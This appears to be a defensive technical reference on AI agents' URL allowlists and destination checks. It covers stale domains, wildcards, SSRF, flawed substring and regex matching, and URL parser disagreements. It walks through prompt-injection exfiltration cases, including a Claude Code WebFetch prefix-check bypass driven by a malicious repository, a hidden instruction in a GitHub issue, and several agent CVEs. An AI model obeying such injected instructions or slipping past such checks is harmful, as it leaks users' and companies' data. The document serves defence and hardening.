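Noma reported the problem on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, from September 8, made its agents check links against its Trusted URLs list. In its alert, the company described the change as a way to protect data after a prompt injection succeeds. It likewise told Martin that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted URLs, but did not mention the expired domain.

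The new check covers more of what an agent can do, but it still depends on people keeping a list of trusted URLs current. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, each entry applies to the customer's whole Salesforce organization, not only its agents. An agent may therefore be able to reach a domain that someone added years ago so that a page could show a logo. Salesforce lets administrators enter a description for each trusted URL but doesn't require one, so a later reviewer may not know why an entry is there.

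### How often trust outlives a registration

Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured how often other systems continue to rely on domain registrations that have ended. The systems differ mainly in when they check ownership:

| System | When it checks the domain | Stale share |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, older method (links domains to cryptocurrency wallets) | Once | 24% |
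| Maven Central (publishes Java software under domain-based names) | Once | 15% |
| Web certificates for newly registered domains | When issuing each certificate, which later expires | About 2.7% |
| ENS, newer method | At every use | 0%, by design |

Most companies check that they own a domain only once, when they add it to their allowlist. The share of stale domains on Acme's allowlist should be well below 15%, since a business is much less likely to let its main domain lapse than a hobbyist who once published Java code. Most of Acme's risk comes from its minor domains, such as those for old products, conferences and acquired companies.

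The study probably undercounts stale links. It can't detect a domain that changed owners without a new registration, for example through a sale, and it may miss domains that someone else registered immediately after they became available.

Most of the stale links in ENS and Maven Central arose because owners didn't renew their domains, and the losses cluster around anniversaries of registration. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues conclude that yearly checks timed to those anniversaries are the most efficient. With a yearly check, though, a stranger could control one of Acme's domains for months before Acme noticed. Domains with common endings such as .com are deleted about 80 days after they expire, so a monthly check would usually find a lapse in time for Acme to recover the domain.

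Acme could automate this with RDAP, a public lookup service for domain registrations that often gives the date the current registration began. Acme can save that date when it lists a domain and look it up again later. If the new date is later, the old registration ended and someone registered the domain again. Some country-code endings have no RDAP service, and others, including Germany's .de, leave out the date, so Acme would have to check those domains with its registrar.

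### What a wildcard trusts

The stale Salesforce entry was a wildcard, *.my-salesforce-cms.com, so it covered any subdomain the new owner created. Many companies write similar wildcard rules for domains they still own. A rule for *.acme.example generally covers every subdomain of acme.example, though products differ in which names a wildcard matches.

A list containing only api.acme.example and crm.acme.example limits trust to two services. The wildcard *.acme.example extends it to the help desk, the forgotten promotion site, and any test server that a developer put online last week. It also covers future hosts, so anyone who can add a DNS record under acme.example can expand the agent's permissions without changing the policy, including, perhaps, someone in marketing who doesn't know the agent exists.

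The risk grows with the number of names. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each host has an independent 1% chance of being under someone else's control. The chance that at least one of *n* hosts is under someone else's control is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each host independently has a 1% chance of having been abandoned, the chance that at least one has been abandoned is about 2% with two hosts and 63% with 100. An attacker who can choose the destination needs only one abandoned host. The real difference is probably larger, because a billing API that people use every day is less likely to have been abandoned than an average subdomain.

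Wildcards save work because Acme's engineers can launch a new API without waiting for someone to update the policy, and the agent doesn't need to ask anyone about it.

A reasonable compromise is to reserve part of the domain for internal APIs. Acme could give them names such as billing.internal.acme.example and trust *.internal.acme.example. This works if only one team can create names there and that team never points them at vendors or temporary cloud services. Otherwise, the name doesn't show that an endpoint is internal.

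### Zero trust and network location

The usual objection to dividing destinations into internal and external comes from zero trust, a security approach in which nothing is trusted just because it is on the company's network. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, says that "Network location alone does not imply trust."

NIST is responding to an older design in which a firewall surrounds the company's network and anyone inside can reach many systems. An attacker who gets past the firewall can move from machine to machine. NIST compares such a network to an airport terminal, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. NIST recommends moving the checkpoint closer to each resource to make the area of automatic trust as small as possible.

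NIST assumes that the company may not own every device on its network, as with the contractor's server in the table of hard cases, and that some of the company's resources are on other people's infrastructure, as with the cloud account in the same table. NIST also says that access to one resource shouldn't automatically give access to another, and that each grant should carry the least privilege the task requires, but Acme's rule meets neither standard.

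Most of NIST's guidance is about whether a service should trust whoever is making a request, but it also applies to Acme's rule, which is about whether the agent should trust the destination. NIST tells companies to assume an attacker is already on the network and to authenticate all connections, so the agent should verify the service's identity as well as prove its own.

One argument for Acme's rule is that it only determines when to prompt a person. The billing API can still require credentials and check whether the agent may read a particular invoice. If the agent makes 200 calls a day and 180 go to Acme's two APIs, allowing those hosts by default cuts prompts from 200 to 20 a day.

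NIST's guidance is compatible with this reply. NIST lists network location among the facts a policy may consider, and expects most organizations to combine zero trust with perimeter defenses. Its warning is against relying on network location alone. The default is reasonable if each API also checks the agent's identity and permissions, but much harder to defend if the allowlist is the only protection.

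The reply also doesn't justify treating every private address as internal, because allowing api.acme.example and crm.acme.example by name avoids the same 180 prompts. Allowing every other machine on the network adds risk and avoids no more prompts unless the agent needs those machines.

### Private addresses can be the more dangerous target

An agent's requests to machines inside the network can do as much harm as sending data out of the company, because those machines may accept commands from anyone who can connect to them. Whoever set up an internal database or test server may have relied on the network to keep outsiders away and never added a login.

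Server-side request forgery (SSRF) exploits this. An attacker who can't reach an internal machine tricks a server that can into sending the request, which is another case of the confused deputy. Ordinary web applications are vulnerable when they fetch an address that a user supplies. An agent with http_request fetches addresses as part of its job, so an attacker only has to influence which one it picks.

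Cloud metadata services are a well-known target. A program on a cloud machine can ask the service for facts about that machine, often including temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. The usual address is 169.254.169.254, which is link-local, so it only works from the machine itself or its immediate network. A policy that allowed all non-public addresses could let the agent fetch those credentials and put them in its next message.

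NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in a restricted environment, treats private addresses with more suspicion than public ones. All outgoing connections go through a proxy, and the proxy refuses any destination that the policy doesn't list. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a further step: after the policy allows a connection, the proxy looks up the host's address and applies these rules:

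| How the destination got into the policy | If the address is private |
|---|---|
| The user listed the exact host name | Allow |
| The user listed a wildcard, or no host name | Block, unless the policy also lists the address under allowed_ips |
| OpenShell's policy advisor proposed it | Block, until someone separately adds the address to allowed_ips |

No setting allows access to loopback addresses, which a machine uses to contact itself, or to link-local addresses, which include the metadata address. The policy fails to load if allowed_ips includes a range that overlaps either.

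Suppose crm.acme.example has the private address 10.0.5.20. Acme can declare it by name in OpenShell's policy format:

```yaml
network_policies:
  acme_crm:
    endpoints:
      - host: crm.acme.example
        port: 443
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
```

(The last two lines limit which program may connect.) If Acme used a wildcard instead, it would also have to name the address:

```yaml
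      - host: "*.acme.example"
        port: 443
        allowed_ips: ["10.0.5.20/32"]
```

The "/32" restricts the entry to that one address. If a developer creates test.acme.example and points it at a private database, the wildcard matches the name but the proxy rejects the address, so the agent doesn't gain access to the database. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, OpenShell also refuses to load a wildcard as broad as *.com.

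This design stops a broad name rule from unintentionally letting an agent explore the private network. It still relies on whoever manages DNS, because an exact name may resolve to any ordinary private address. If someone repointed crm.acme.example at the payroll database, this check wouldn't block the connection. The design also doesn't verify who runs a machine, so an administrator could list the contractor's server by name and the proxy would allow it.

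### A working definition

Neither a service's name nor its address shows who runs it, so someone has to find out and record it. Some products define "internal" as anything on the administrator's list. Waxell's *Network Policy*, the documentation for one agent-control product, describes an "internal-only" mode that treats every unlisted domain as external and blocks it. The mode does nothing if the list is empty, because "there is nothing to be 'external' to." In Acme's rule, an empty list should instead make every call wait for approval.

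For the rest of this reference, **an endpoint is internal if its host appears by its full name on a list that Acme maintains, with a named owner, a stated purpose and a review date that hasn't passed.** Everything else is external, including other hosts under acme.example and other machines on Acme's network. Acme's list might look like this:

| Host | Owner | Purpose | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|
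| api.acme.example | Head of billing systems | Look up invoices | March 1, 2027 |
| crm.acme.example | Head of sales systems | Look up and update customer records | March 1, 2027 |
| acme-files.cloud.example | Finance operations manager | Store monthly reports | January 15, 2027 |

Before adding a host, the owner should find out who controls its name, what the name points to, who runs the service and who can read what arrives there. A later reviewer can use the recorded purpose to judge whether the agent still needs the host. The owner should be a person or a role that somebody always fills, since an entry that belongs to a disbanded project team has no owner in practice. Microsoft similarly recommends cataloguing a company's cloud endpoints and the people responsible for them, and provides a script that exports the endpoints to a file.

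Software should enforce the review date. If the owner misses it, the policy should require approval for calls to that host instead of allowing them automatically. A missed review then causes a few needless approvals, whereas with only a calendar reminder it would leave the host trusted indefinitely. Expiry similarly limits the damage from stale web certificates, since even a forgotten certificate eventually stops working.

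Control of a host can also pass to someone else between reviews, so Acme should automatically check domain registrations and scan for dangling DNS records at least monthly. It should also review an entry early when the entry's owner leaves, its DNS record changes, or Acme plans to shut down the service.

Under this definition, the public API and the cloud account are internal because Acme has checked and listed them. The vendor's help desk and the contractor's server are external, so calls to them need approval. promo.acme.example is external too, but Acme should still delete its DNS record, because customers and other software may trust the name even if the agent doesn't. Acme should also remove acme-events.example from every list of trusted domains, including those not used by agents.

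## Matching a domain name inside payload text

Acme's list of internal hosts is useful only if the check compares it with the host that will receive the request. To do that, software has to find the URL in the tool call and take it apart. A programmer in a hurry might search the whole payload for the company's domain instead:

```
if payload contains "acme.example": allow
otherwise: ask
```

This test is a substring match, which succeeds if a given string appears anywhere in the text. With this test, the second premise is false, because a payload can mention acme.example while the request goes to another company's machine.

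### Why the shortcut is tempting

A single condition that matches a domain name in the payload text covers every tool, whichever argument holds the address. Acme's agent might have an http_request tool with an argument named url, a notification tool with an argument named callback, and a file-transfer tool that puts the address inside a nested object. Rules about particular arguments need an entry for each tool, and someone has to remember to add one for each new tool.

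People do forget to restrict every tool that can send data out. PolicyLayer's *Blocking Outbound Exfiltration Through MCP Fetch and HTTP Tools*, a post by a vendor of policy software, lists fetch, http_request, web_search and read_url as such tools. Its sample policy allows calls by default and restricts URLs only for http_request and fetch, so an agent with read_url could use it to reach any address. A search of every payload would at least have examined those calls.

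Policy products also make text matching easy to write. PolicyLayer has a "contains" operator, and Interven's *Policies* documentation lists the conditions body_contains_any and body_contains_all. Interven's example blocks Slack messages that contain phrases such as "do not share". To allow messages that contain a domain name instead, an administrator only has to change the phrase to acme.example and the action from deny to allow.

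Matching a domain name anywhere in the payload text would also seem to work to someone who tried only two obvious calls. A search for overdue invoices at api.acme.example runs because its payload contains the name, while a fetch from news.example requires approval because its payload doesn't.

### Eight calls and five tests

The table below compares the shortcut with four stricter tests. Assume that http_request accepts a whole URL again, and that it completes a relative path such as /v1/orders by adding https://api.acme.example in front. The tests allow a call under these conditions:

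- **Payload contains:** acme.example appears anywhere in the call.
- **URL contains:** acme.example appears anywhere in the URL.
- **URL starts:** the URL starts with https://api.acme.example.
- **Host ends:** the host ends with acme.example.
- **Host equals:** the host is exactly api.acme.example.

The two host tests turn relative paths into full URLs, extract the host and ignore case. The other three tests compare the text as written. Bold marks a wrong verdict.

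| Call | Goes to Acme? | Payload contains | URL contains | URL starts | Host ends | Host equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://api.acme.example/v1/orders` | Yes | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| `https://API.ACME.EXAMPLE/v1/orders` | Yes | **ask** | **ask** | **ask** | allow | allow |
| `/v1/orders` | Yes | **ask** | **ask** | **ask** | allow | allow |
| `https://partner.example/v1/orders`, with acme.example in the body | No | **allow** | ask | ask | ask | ask |
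| `https://partner.example/v1/orders?ref=acme.example` | No | **allow** | **allow** | ask | ask | ask |
| `https://api.acme.example.partner.example/v1/orders` | No | **allow** | **allow** | **allow** | ask | ask |
| `https://notacme.example/v1/orders` | No | **allow** | **allow** | ask | **allow** | ask |
| `https://api.acme.example@partner.example/v1/orders` | No | **allow** | **allow** | **allow** | ask | ask |
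| **False allows** | | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Needless approvals** | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut allows all five external calls and holds two of the three internal ones.

The long host name passes the "URL starts" test because people read it from the left, while the domain name system assigns control from the right. Whoever owns partner.example can create any name that ends in .partner.example, including one that begins with Acme's. Anyone could register notacme.example, a separate domain that ends with the same twelve characters as Acme's. In the last call, api.acme.example is only user information, and the request goes to partner.example.

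If the three text tests ignored capitalization, each would cause one needless approval instead of two, but all the false allows would remain. The relative path is harder to fix because it contains no host. Allowing every URL that starts with a slash would be a mistake, because a URL that starts with two slashes names a host, even though *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005) also counts it as relative. The check has to resolve the address to a full URL before it examines the host.

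The external calls are in the table because each breaks at least one test, and everyday traffic contains few hosts like notacme.example, so these counts are not error rates. But an attacker who can influence the URL needs only one form that gets through.

The exact test would compare the host with each entry on Acme's real list. This would also fix two errors that the table leaves out. The shortcut holds calls to acme-files.cloud.example, which is on the list, and allows calls to the vendor's help desk at support.acme.example, which isn't.

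### Company data contains the company's name

The external call with acme.example in its body may look contrived, but it is the most common of the five. Here is the agent sending a payment reminder through the outside email service:

```json
{
  "name": "http_request",
  "arguments": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "https://api.mailer.example/v1/send",
    "body": {
      "from": "billing@acme.example",
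      "to": "accounts@customer.example",
      "text": "Your invoice is overdue."
    }
  }
}
```

The sender's address contains acme.example, so the shortcut allows the call. Every email that Acme sends has such an address, so nobody would ever see an approval request for the email service, even with no attacker or strange URL involved.

Stolen data would usually get through in the same way. A staff directory is full of acme.example addresses, and internal documents link to other internal documents. The more company material a call contains, the more likely the shortcut is to allow it. In PolicyLayer's example of prompt injection, a GitHub issue contains a hidden instruction to post the contents of internal-roadmap.md to an outside address. If that file had a single link to an acme.example page, the shortcut would allow the call, even if the attacker didn't know about the rule. An attacker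 who knew the rule could also tell the agent to add the domain name to the payload.

The shortcut also hinders some of Acme's safest tools. Every use of the narrow tool find_overdue_invoices would need approval, because its payload holds only a customer number and not acme.example.

Searching the payload for a trusted domain name is flawed because the payload mixes the destination with data that other people can influence. The agent copies parts of customer emails, supplier quotes and web forms filled in by strangers into its calls, so the text these people write can affect whether a message is allowed to be sent.

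Searching a whole tool call for a domain name treats the URL and the body as a single string, even though they arrive in separate arguments. Prompt injection exploits a similar mixture inside the model, but in a tool call a reliable separation already exists. Policy languages generally preserve it. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, a specification for checking agents' actions, defines a condition as a field, an operator and a value, so the rule writer has to specify which part of the call to examine.

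Matching against only the URL excludes the request body, but the URL's path, query and user information (the part before the @ sign) can also contain a trusted domain name.

### Prefix and suffix checks in real software

Programmers search URLs for trusted names often enough that GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, has a rule for it. GitHub's *Incomplete URL substring sanitization* calls the method "very prone to errors" and gives the fault a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The page works through an example in JavaScript:

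1. The program searches the whole URL for example.com. An attacker can put that name in the path or query of another site's address.
2. The program extracts the host and searches that. It still accepts evil-example.com and example.com.evil-example.net.
3. The program checks whether the host is on a list of full names. GitHub marks this version as good.

The remedy is to extract the host and compare it carefully, because a careless comparison can still accept the wrong host. GitHub also warns that a substring check can succeed by accident, as it does with Acme's payment reminder.

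Claude Code's WebFetch tool had a built-in list of sites, such as docs.python.org, that it could fetch from without asking the user. According to *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 1.0.111 only tested whether a domain started with a trusted name. An attacker could therefore pass the test with a domain such as modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com. The entry gives a severity of 7.1.

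In Praetorian's *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI*, Siddhant Kalgutkar describes finding the fault. While using Claude Code to audit software, Kalgutkar noticed that it asked permission to fetch from some sites but not others. Kalgutkar recovered a readable version of the program's code and found the check, then set up a server under a domain name that began with a trusted one and obtained a valid certificate for it. Using a code repository that contained malicious instructions, Kalgutkar got Claude Code to send data from the test machine to that server without asking permission. Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day and released a fix soon after.

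The test is useful evidence because it covers the whole sequence, from a hostile instruction to data leaving the machine. An ordinary unlisted domain would have triggered a prompt, but the faulty comparison removed the prompt for the kind of domain an attacker would choose.

Other software for agents has made similar mistakes:

- **Apify's documentation tool** tested whether a URL started with https://docs.apify.com, with no slash at the end. Corgea's *Apify Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* reproduces the advisory, which lists both a longer host name and the @ form as ways past the check, though it is less sure that the tool would follow the @ form. The tool returned whatever page it fetched to the model, so a false allow could bring hostile instructions in as well as send data out.
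- **LangChain's web crawler** has a setting, on by default, that should keep it on one site. It compared the beginnings of URLs, so a page could lead it to another site whose address began the same way, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26019 Detail*.
- **Open WebUI**, a platform for running AI models, looked at the end of the whole URL. With company.com on its allowlist, it refused a legitimate call to api.company.com/status and accepted attacker.example/path/company.com. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3603*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, adds that another part of the program did examine the host but let evilcorp.com match corp.com.

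Open WebUI fixed this by accepting a host only if it equals the listed name or ends with a dot followed by that name. In the table of eight calls, requiring the dot would correct the one false allow in the "Host ends" column. The check would still allow every subdomain of acme.example, as a wildcard does.

Browser Use, a program that lets agents operate a web browser, put the dot in the right place when it compared domain names, but it could still compare the wrong text. To remove the port number, it kept only the text before the first colon. A URL can also have a colon between a username and a password, so if a trusted name was in the username's position, the program checked that name as the host. OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) rates the fault 9.3, higher than any of the others here.

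The same kind of error can expose login credentials. Checkmarx's *Permissive List of Allowed Inputs* describes software that used substring matching to decide which hosts should receive them, so an attacker could collect credentials by including the expected text in a host name.

Advisories show that the mistake has made it into published products whose developers meant to restrict destinations. They don't establish how common these checks are, because they record only the faults that somebody found and reported.

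### Patterns that end too soon

Many policies describe permitted URLs with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. A dot in a regular expression matches any character, so a literal dot needs a backslash before it. A ^ anchors the pattern to the start of the text, and a $ anchors it to the end. Omitting the backslash or either anchor can make a rule match more URLs than intended, even though the rule still looks correct.

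GitHub's *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames* covers the missing backslash. In its example, a programmer wants to accept www.example.com, but the pattern also accepts wwwXexample.com, a different domain that an attacker could register. GitHub's corrected pattern escapes the dots:

```
^((www|beta)\.)?example\.com
```

This fixes the fault the page describes, but the pattern still has no end anchor, so it matches example.com.evil-example.net, one of the names GitHub's page on substrings warns about. A $ at the end would exclude that name.

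GitHub's *Missing regular expression anchor* describes a subtler mistake. In a pattern such as `^www\.example\.com|beta\.example\.com`, the vertical bar means "or", and the `^` applies only to the first alternative, so the second can match anywhere in the text.

PolicyLayer's sample policy avoids most of these mistakes. Its pattern for permitted URLs is:

```
^https://(api\.acme\.com|docs\.acme\.com|github\.com/acme/)
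```

PolicyLayer's example company is also called Acme, but its domain is acme.com. Backslashes escape the dots, and the parentheses make the ^ apply to all three alternatives. However, the first two alternatives don't mark the end of the host, so a URL that starts with https://api.acme.com.partner.example matches, just as the longer host name passed Claude Code's old check. The GitHub alternative doesn't have this problem because a slash follows .com.

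Other parts of the sample limit the damage for http_request by blocking requests that write data, such as POST, and URLs that contain certain suspicious names. But a GET request can still carry stolen data in its query string, and the sample's rule for the fetch tool has neither protection.

The repair is one slash in each of the first two alternatives:

```
^https://(api\.acme\.com/|docs\.acme\.com/|github\.com/acme/)
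```

A host can't contain a slash, so a longer name can't match. If the "URL starts" test in the table also required the final slash, as in https://api.acme.example/, it would have no false allows and the same two needless approvals.

Text matching on a URL can therefore be safe, at least on these eight calls, but it is brittle. Acme's invoice search uses port 8443, so its URL has a colon where the improved test requires a slash, and the call would need approval until someone added another entry. The test is also reliable only if the software sending the request interprets the URL the same way, which the next section examines.

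PolicyLayer argues that a deterministic check is trustworthy because "Either the URL is on the list or it isn't." A persuasive email can't change the result of such a check, but a faulty pattern fails the same way every time, so an attacker who finds one URL that passes can keep using it.

Automated scanning may not catch such a pattern. GitHub's CodeQL has a version of the anchor rule for Go, the programming language whose pattern syntax PolicyLayer uses, but it examines source code and would probably miss a pattern that an administrator types into a policy file. Acme should test any pattern on calls like the eight in the table before relying on it.

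OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, has had this problem too. After a user approves an app, the login server sends a secret code to a web address that the app registered earlier. Some servers let apps register a pattern instead of a full address. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the internet standards body IETF, reports several successful attacks on flaws in this matching. In its example, an app registers `https://*.somesite.example/*` to cover its subdomains. A naive server lets the first asterisk match any characters, so it accepts `https://attacker.example/.somesite.example` and sends the code to the attacker.

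The IETF concluded that pattern matching was too hard to implement and manage correctly. It now requires servers to compare the whole address exactly, except for the port number when an app runs on the user's own device. Acme can't require an exact match for the whole address, because an API's paths and queries change from call to call, but it can require one for the host.

### Patterns for shell commands

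An agent that can run shell commands raises the same problem in a harder form. The program curl sends web requests, and its commands mix the address with options, variables and other text. In Claude Code, someone might try to limit curl to one site with this rule:

```
Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)
```

Anthropic warns that patterns like this are "fragile" and lists ways a command can reach GitHub without matching the pattern. The command might put an option before the address, use https instead of http, follow a short link that redirects to GitHub, or keep the address in a variable.

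In an allow rule, each of these prompts the user to approve a command that the rule's author meant to permit. The indirect danger is that an irritated user replaces the rule with Bash(curl *), which permits every address.

The pattern can also match too much. An asterisk in a Bash rule matches any text, including spaces, and curl accepts several addresses in one command, so the pattern also matches a command that names GitHub first and an unrelated site second. Anthropic's list doesn't mention this case, but it matters more than the others for a company worried about leaks.

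Anthropic advises either blocking curl and similar programs and having the agent use WebFetch, whose rules compare the host, or writing a hook that checks the URLs in each command. A deny rule for curl doesn't match when a command gives the program's full path or runs it inside another shell, so Anthropic also recommends a network restriction that doesn't depend on the command's text.

WebFetch rules don't accept text patterns for the whole URL, and they limit what a wildcard in a host name can match. The rule example.* covers example.org but not example.evil.com, because the asterisk can't match a dot. Anthropic says this keeps the wildcard from matching domains an attacker could register. It does exclude names under evil.com, but an attacker might still be able to register "example" under another ending. Acme should avoid wildcards at the end of a host name.

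### Matching to allow and matching to deny

The harm from a bad match depends on what the match does. Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, separates systems that grant permission on a match from systems that deny it. For Acme's calls, the worst results are:

| Error | If a match allows the call | If a match denies the call |
|---|---|---|
| False match: the check finds a match that isn't real | A forbidden call goes through | A legitimate call fails |
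| Missed match: the check overlooks a real match | A legitimate call waits or fails | A forbidden call goes through |

Thaler notes that people almost always regard excess permission as far worse than a refusal. In line with this, the URL standard's comparison methods try to "minimize false negatives while strictly avoiding false positives", so software that can't tell whether two URLs are equivalent should treat them as different. This default suits an allowlist but not a blocklist, where a missed match can let a forbidden request through.

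Administrators could also use Open WebUI's filter to block hosts, but it matched a blocked name only at the very end of the URL. Any URL with a path after the host got through, which includes most API calls. OpenClaw, an AI agent program, had a narrower gap. *CVE-2026-53859* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that an attacker could get past OpenClaw's blocklist by adding a dot to the end of a host name. DNS treats the two names as the same, but their text differs. In an allowlist, the same oversight would have caused a needless prompt.

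Claude Code builds this asymmetry into several of its rules:

| Situation | To allow | To deny |
|---|---|---|
| A command line combines several commands | Every command must have permission | One matching command is enough |
| A file path is a link to another file | Both paths must match | Either path is enough |
| A rule tests a single argument of a built-in tool | Not available | Available |

Anthropic explains the last row by saying that one argument's value "wouldn't establish that the call is safe overall". The same objection applies to a rule that allows a call because a domain name appears somewhere in it.

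Text matching is much better at stopping calls than at allowing them. Interven's example refuses a Slack message if it contains "internal only", "do not share" or "deal #". It would also refuse a harmless message congratulating the team on deal #12, but the employee can reword it. If a match triggers an approval request instead of a refusal, a false match only takes up the time someone needs to answer the request.

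A text condition is also safe in an allow rule that names the host, because the condition makes the rule narrower. *Policy Examples*, the documentation for a proxy that checks agents' requests, has a rule that allows calls to api.openai.com only if the request body specifies certain models.

Let *L* be the set of calls to hosts on Acme's list, and *T* the set of calls whose payload contains some text. The possible uses of the text then come out as follows:

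| Use of the text | Calls allowed without approval |
|---|---|
| Allow any call that contains it | *T* |
| Require both a listed host and the text | *L* ∩ *T* |
| Allow listed hosts, but ask or deny if the text appears | *L* \ *T* |

*L* \ *T* means the calls in *L* that are not in *T*. The last two sets are always part of *L*, so a badly chosen phrase can't let the agent reach a new host. *T* can include calls outside *L*. In Progent's terms, adding a text condition to a host rule is a narrowing, while adding a rule that allows any call containing acme.example is an expansion.

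Acme could use text matching like this:

```
deny   if the host is not on the list
       and the payload contains "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY"
ask    if the payload contains "internal only"
allow  if the host is on the list
ask    otherwise
```

The first line stops the agent from sending a private key to an outside host, even if an approver would have allowed it. Files that hold such keys commonly start with that phrase. The second line adds an approval prompt when the agent sends a marked document to an internal host, perhaps because many employees can read what arrives there. Calls to outside hosts need approval with or without the phrase.

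An outside call that contains the company's domain, acme.example, may include employees' addresses or internal links, which the approval screen could highlight. At Acme, though, every payment reminder would trigger the highlight, and approvers would soon stop noticing it. A phrase that rarely appears in ordinary calls would be a better trigger.

*Policy Examples* includes several measures against missed matches, which are easy to produce and can leak data. The proxy can standardize unusual characters and remove invisible ones before it searches a body, and it can reject queries that seem to contain encoded data. It can search the body of an encrypted HTTPS request only if the administrator configures it to decrypt the traffic.

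None of this helps when the wording changes, and agents often reword text. If Acme's agent summarizes a memo marked "internal only", the summary may contain the memo's secrets without the phrase. Sending the summary to partner.example would still require approval because that host isn't on the list, but sending it to a listed host would not. Exact host matching doesn't address that risk, especially on a site where strangers can publish. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes such a case involving Claude Code and Hugging Face.

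## Checking where the request really goes

The exact-host test classified all eight calls correctly, but other software had already extracted the host from each call. A working check has to do this extraction itself, and the request then has to go to the same host that was checked.

### A host check in pseudocode

This function takes the URL from an http_request call and returns a verdict, along with a rebuilt URL for the tool to send:

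```
LISTED = {
  "api.acme.example":         [443, 8443],
  "crm.acme.example":         [443],
  "acme-files.cloud.example": [443]
}

check(url):
  if url contains a backslash, space or control character: deny
  u = parse(url, base = "https://api.acme.example")
  if parsing failed:                 deny
  if u.scheme is not "https":        deny
  if u has a username or password:   deny

  host = u.host in ASCII form and lower case, without a final dot
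  port = u.port, or 443 if the URL has none
  if port is not in LISTED[host] ([443] for unlisted hosts): deny

  safe_url = "https://" + host + ":" + port + u.path_and_query
  if host is in LISTED:  allow safe_url
  otherwise:             ask about safe_url
```

LISTED holds Acme's internal hosts and the ports the agent needs on each. An entry drops out when its review date passes. Here are the verdicts for some awkward URLs:

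| URL in the call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://API.acme.example.:8443/v1/invoices` | allow | Without the capitals and final dot, the host is on the list |
| `//partner.example/v1/orders` | ask | Two slashes introduce a new host |
| `http://api.acme.example/v1/orders` | deny | The connection would be unencrypted |
| `https://api.acme.example@partner.example/v1/orders` | deny | The text before the @ is a username |
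| `https://api.acme.example:9200/` | deny | The list doesn't include port 9200 for this host |

The check requires HTTPS so that the server has to prove with a certificate that it holds the hostname. This also blocks non-web schemes that some libraries accept, such as `file:`, which reads from the local disk. The port limits keep the agent away from other services on the same machine, such as an administrator's console.

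The ASCII step converts international names to the limited set of characters that DNS works with. A name in another script becomes an ASCII form that begins with xn--, and some unusual characters, such as full-width letters, become ordinary ones. The check has to compare the converted name, because that is the name the client will look up.

The check denies odd URLs rather than sending them for approval, because an approver would have trouble reading them and the agent can try again with a plain one.

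If Acme reserves internal.acme.example for its APIs, the check can also allow any host that ends with .internal.acme.example, including the dot at the start.

Parsing a URL is fast, so speed is no reason to search its text instead. According to *Parsing Millions of URLs per Second* (2023), parsing one URL may take about 4 microseconds on average in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would spend less than a thousandth of a second a day parsing URLs.

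### When two parsers disagree

The check should parse URLs with the same library that the HTTP client uses. Otherwise the check can approve one host while the client contacts another.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025) describes a fault in how AutoGPT, an agent program, checked where its requests would go. Versions before 0.4.0 checked the host with Python's urlparse function but sent the request with a separate library, requests. The two extracted different hosts from some malformed URLs, so a user could get AutoGPT to contact a machine that the check should have blocked. The entry gives a severity of 7.5.

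Such disagreements arise partly because URLs have two standards. RFC 3986, published in 2005, defines valid syntax but doesn't specify how programs should handle malformed URLs. In 2012 WHATWG, a group that writes standards for web browsers, proposed a standard that also covers malformed URLs. Most popular browsers follow the WHATWG standard, while curl follows RFC 3986.

The WHATWG URL standard and RFC 3986 differ on tab characters inside a URL. A WHATWG parser ignores the tab, while curl rejects the URL. A backslash is more dangerous because both kinds of parser may accept the URL but read different hosts from it. DZone's *Security Implications of URL Parsing Differentials* explains that a WHATWG parser treats a backslash like a slash, which ends the host. A parser based on RFC 3986 may read past the backslash to a later @ sign and take the host from the text after it.

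WHATWG hopes its URL standard will make RFC 3986 obsolete. *My URL isn't your URL* (daniel.haxx.se, 2016), by curl's creator, objects that the newer standard has parsers guess what users mean and accept extra slashes and embedded white space. That tolerance helps when someone mistypes an address in a browser, but a security check can rely on such a guess only if the HTTP client interprets the URL the same way.

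Claroty's *Exploiting URL Parsing Confusion*, from a joint project with the security firm Snyk, compared 16 URL parsers and found five kinds of inconsistency, including differences in how they handle slashes, backslashes and encoded characters. The project also found eight vulnerabilities in web applications and libraries.

In its article, which DZone reprinted, the security firm Sonar shows a fix that replaces every backslash with a forward slash before the URL is parsed. This removes one parsing discrepancy but not the others. Acme's check rejects any URL that contains backslashes, spaces or control characters. This has little effect on legitimate URLs, which can encode these characters.

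The rebuilt URL gives broader protection and also helps when the check and the client can't share a library, perhaps because they run on different machines. Its host is in lower-case ASCII, with no username before it and a port after it, so any parser should find the same host. This works only if the tool sends the rebuilt URL, because the client would parse the agent's original text again and might find a different host.

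### What *.acme.example matches

Wildcard matching differs between products, even when they check the right host. The table below compares how four of them handle the pattern `*.acme.example`. One of the four is the list that Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used to restrict coding agents in an experiment in *Permission Denied*.

| Product or list | acme.example | api.acme.example | eu.api.acme.example |
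|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's agent sandboxes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenShell | No | Yes | No |
| Davidovich and colleagues' list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waxell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

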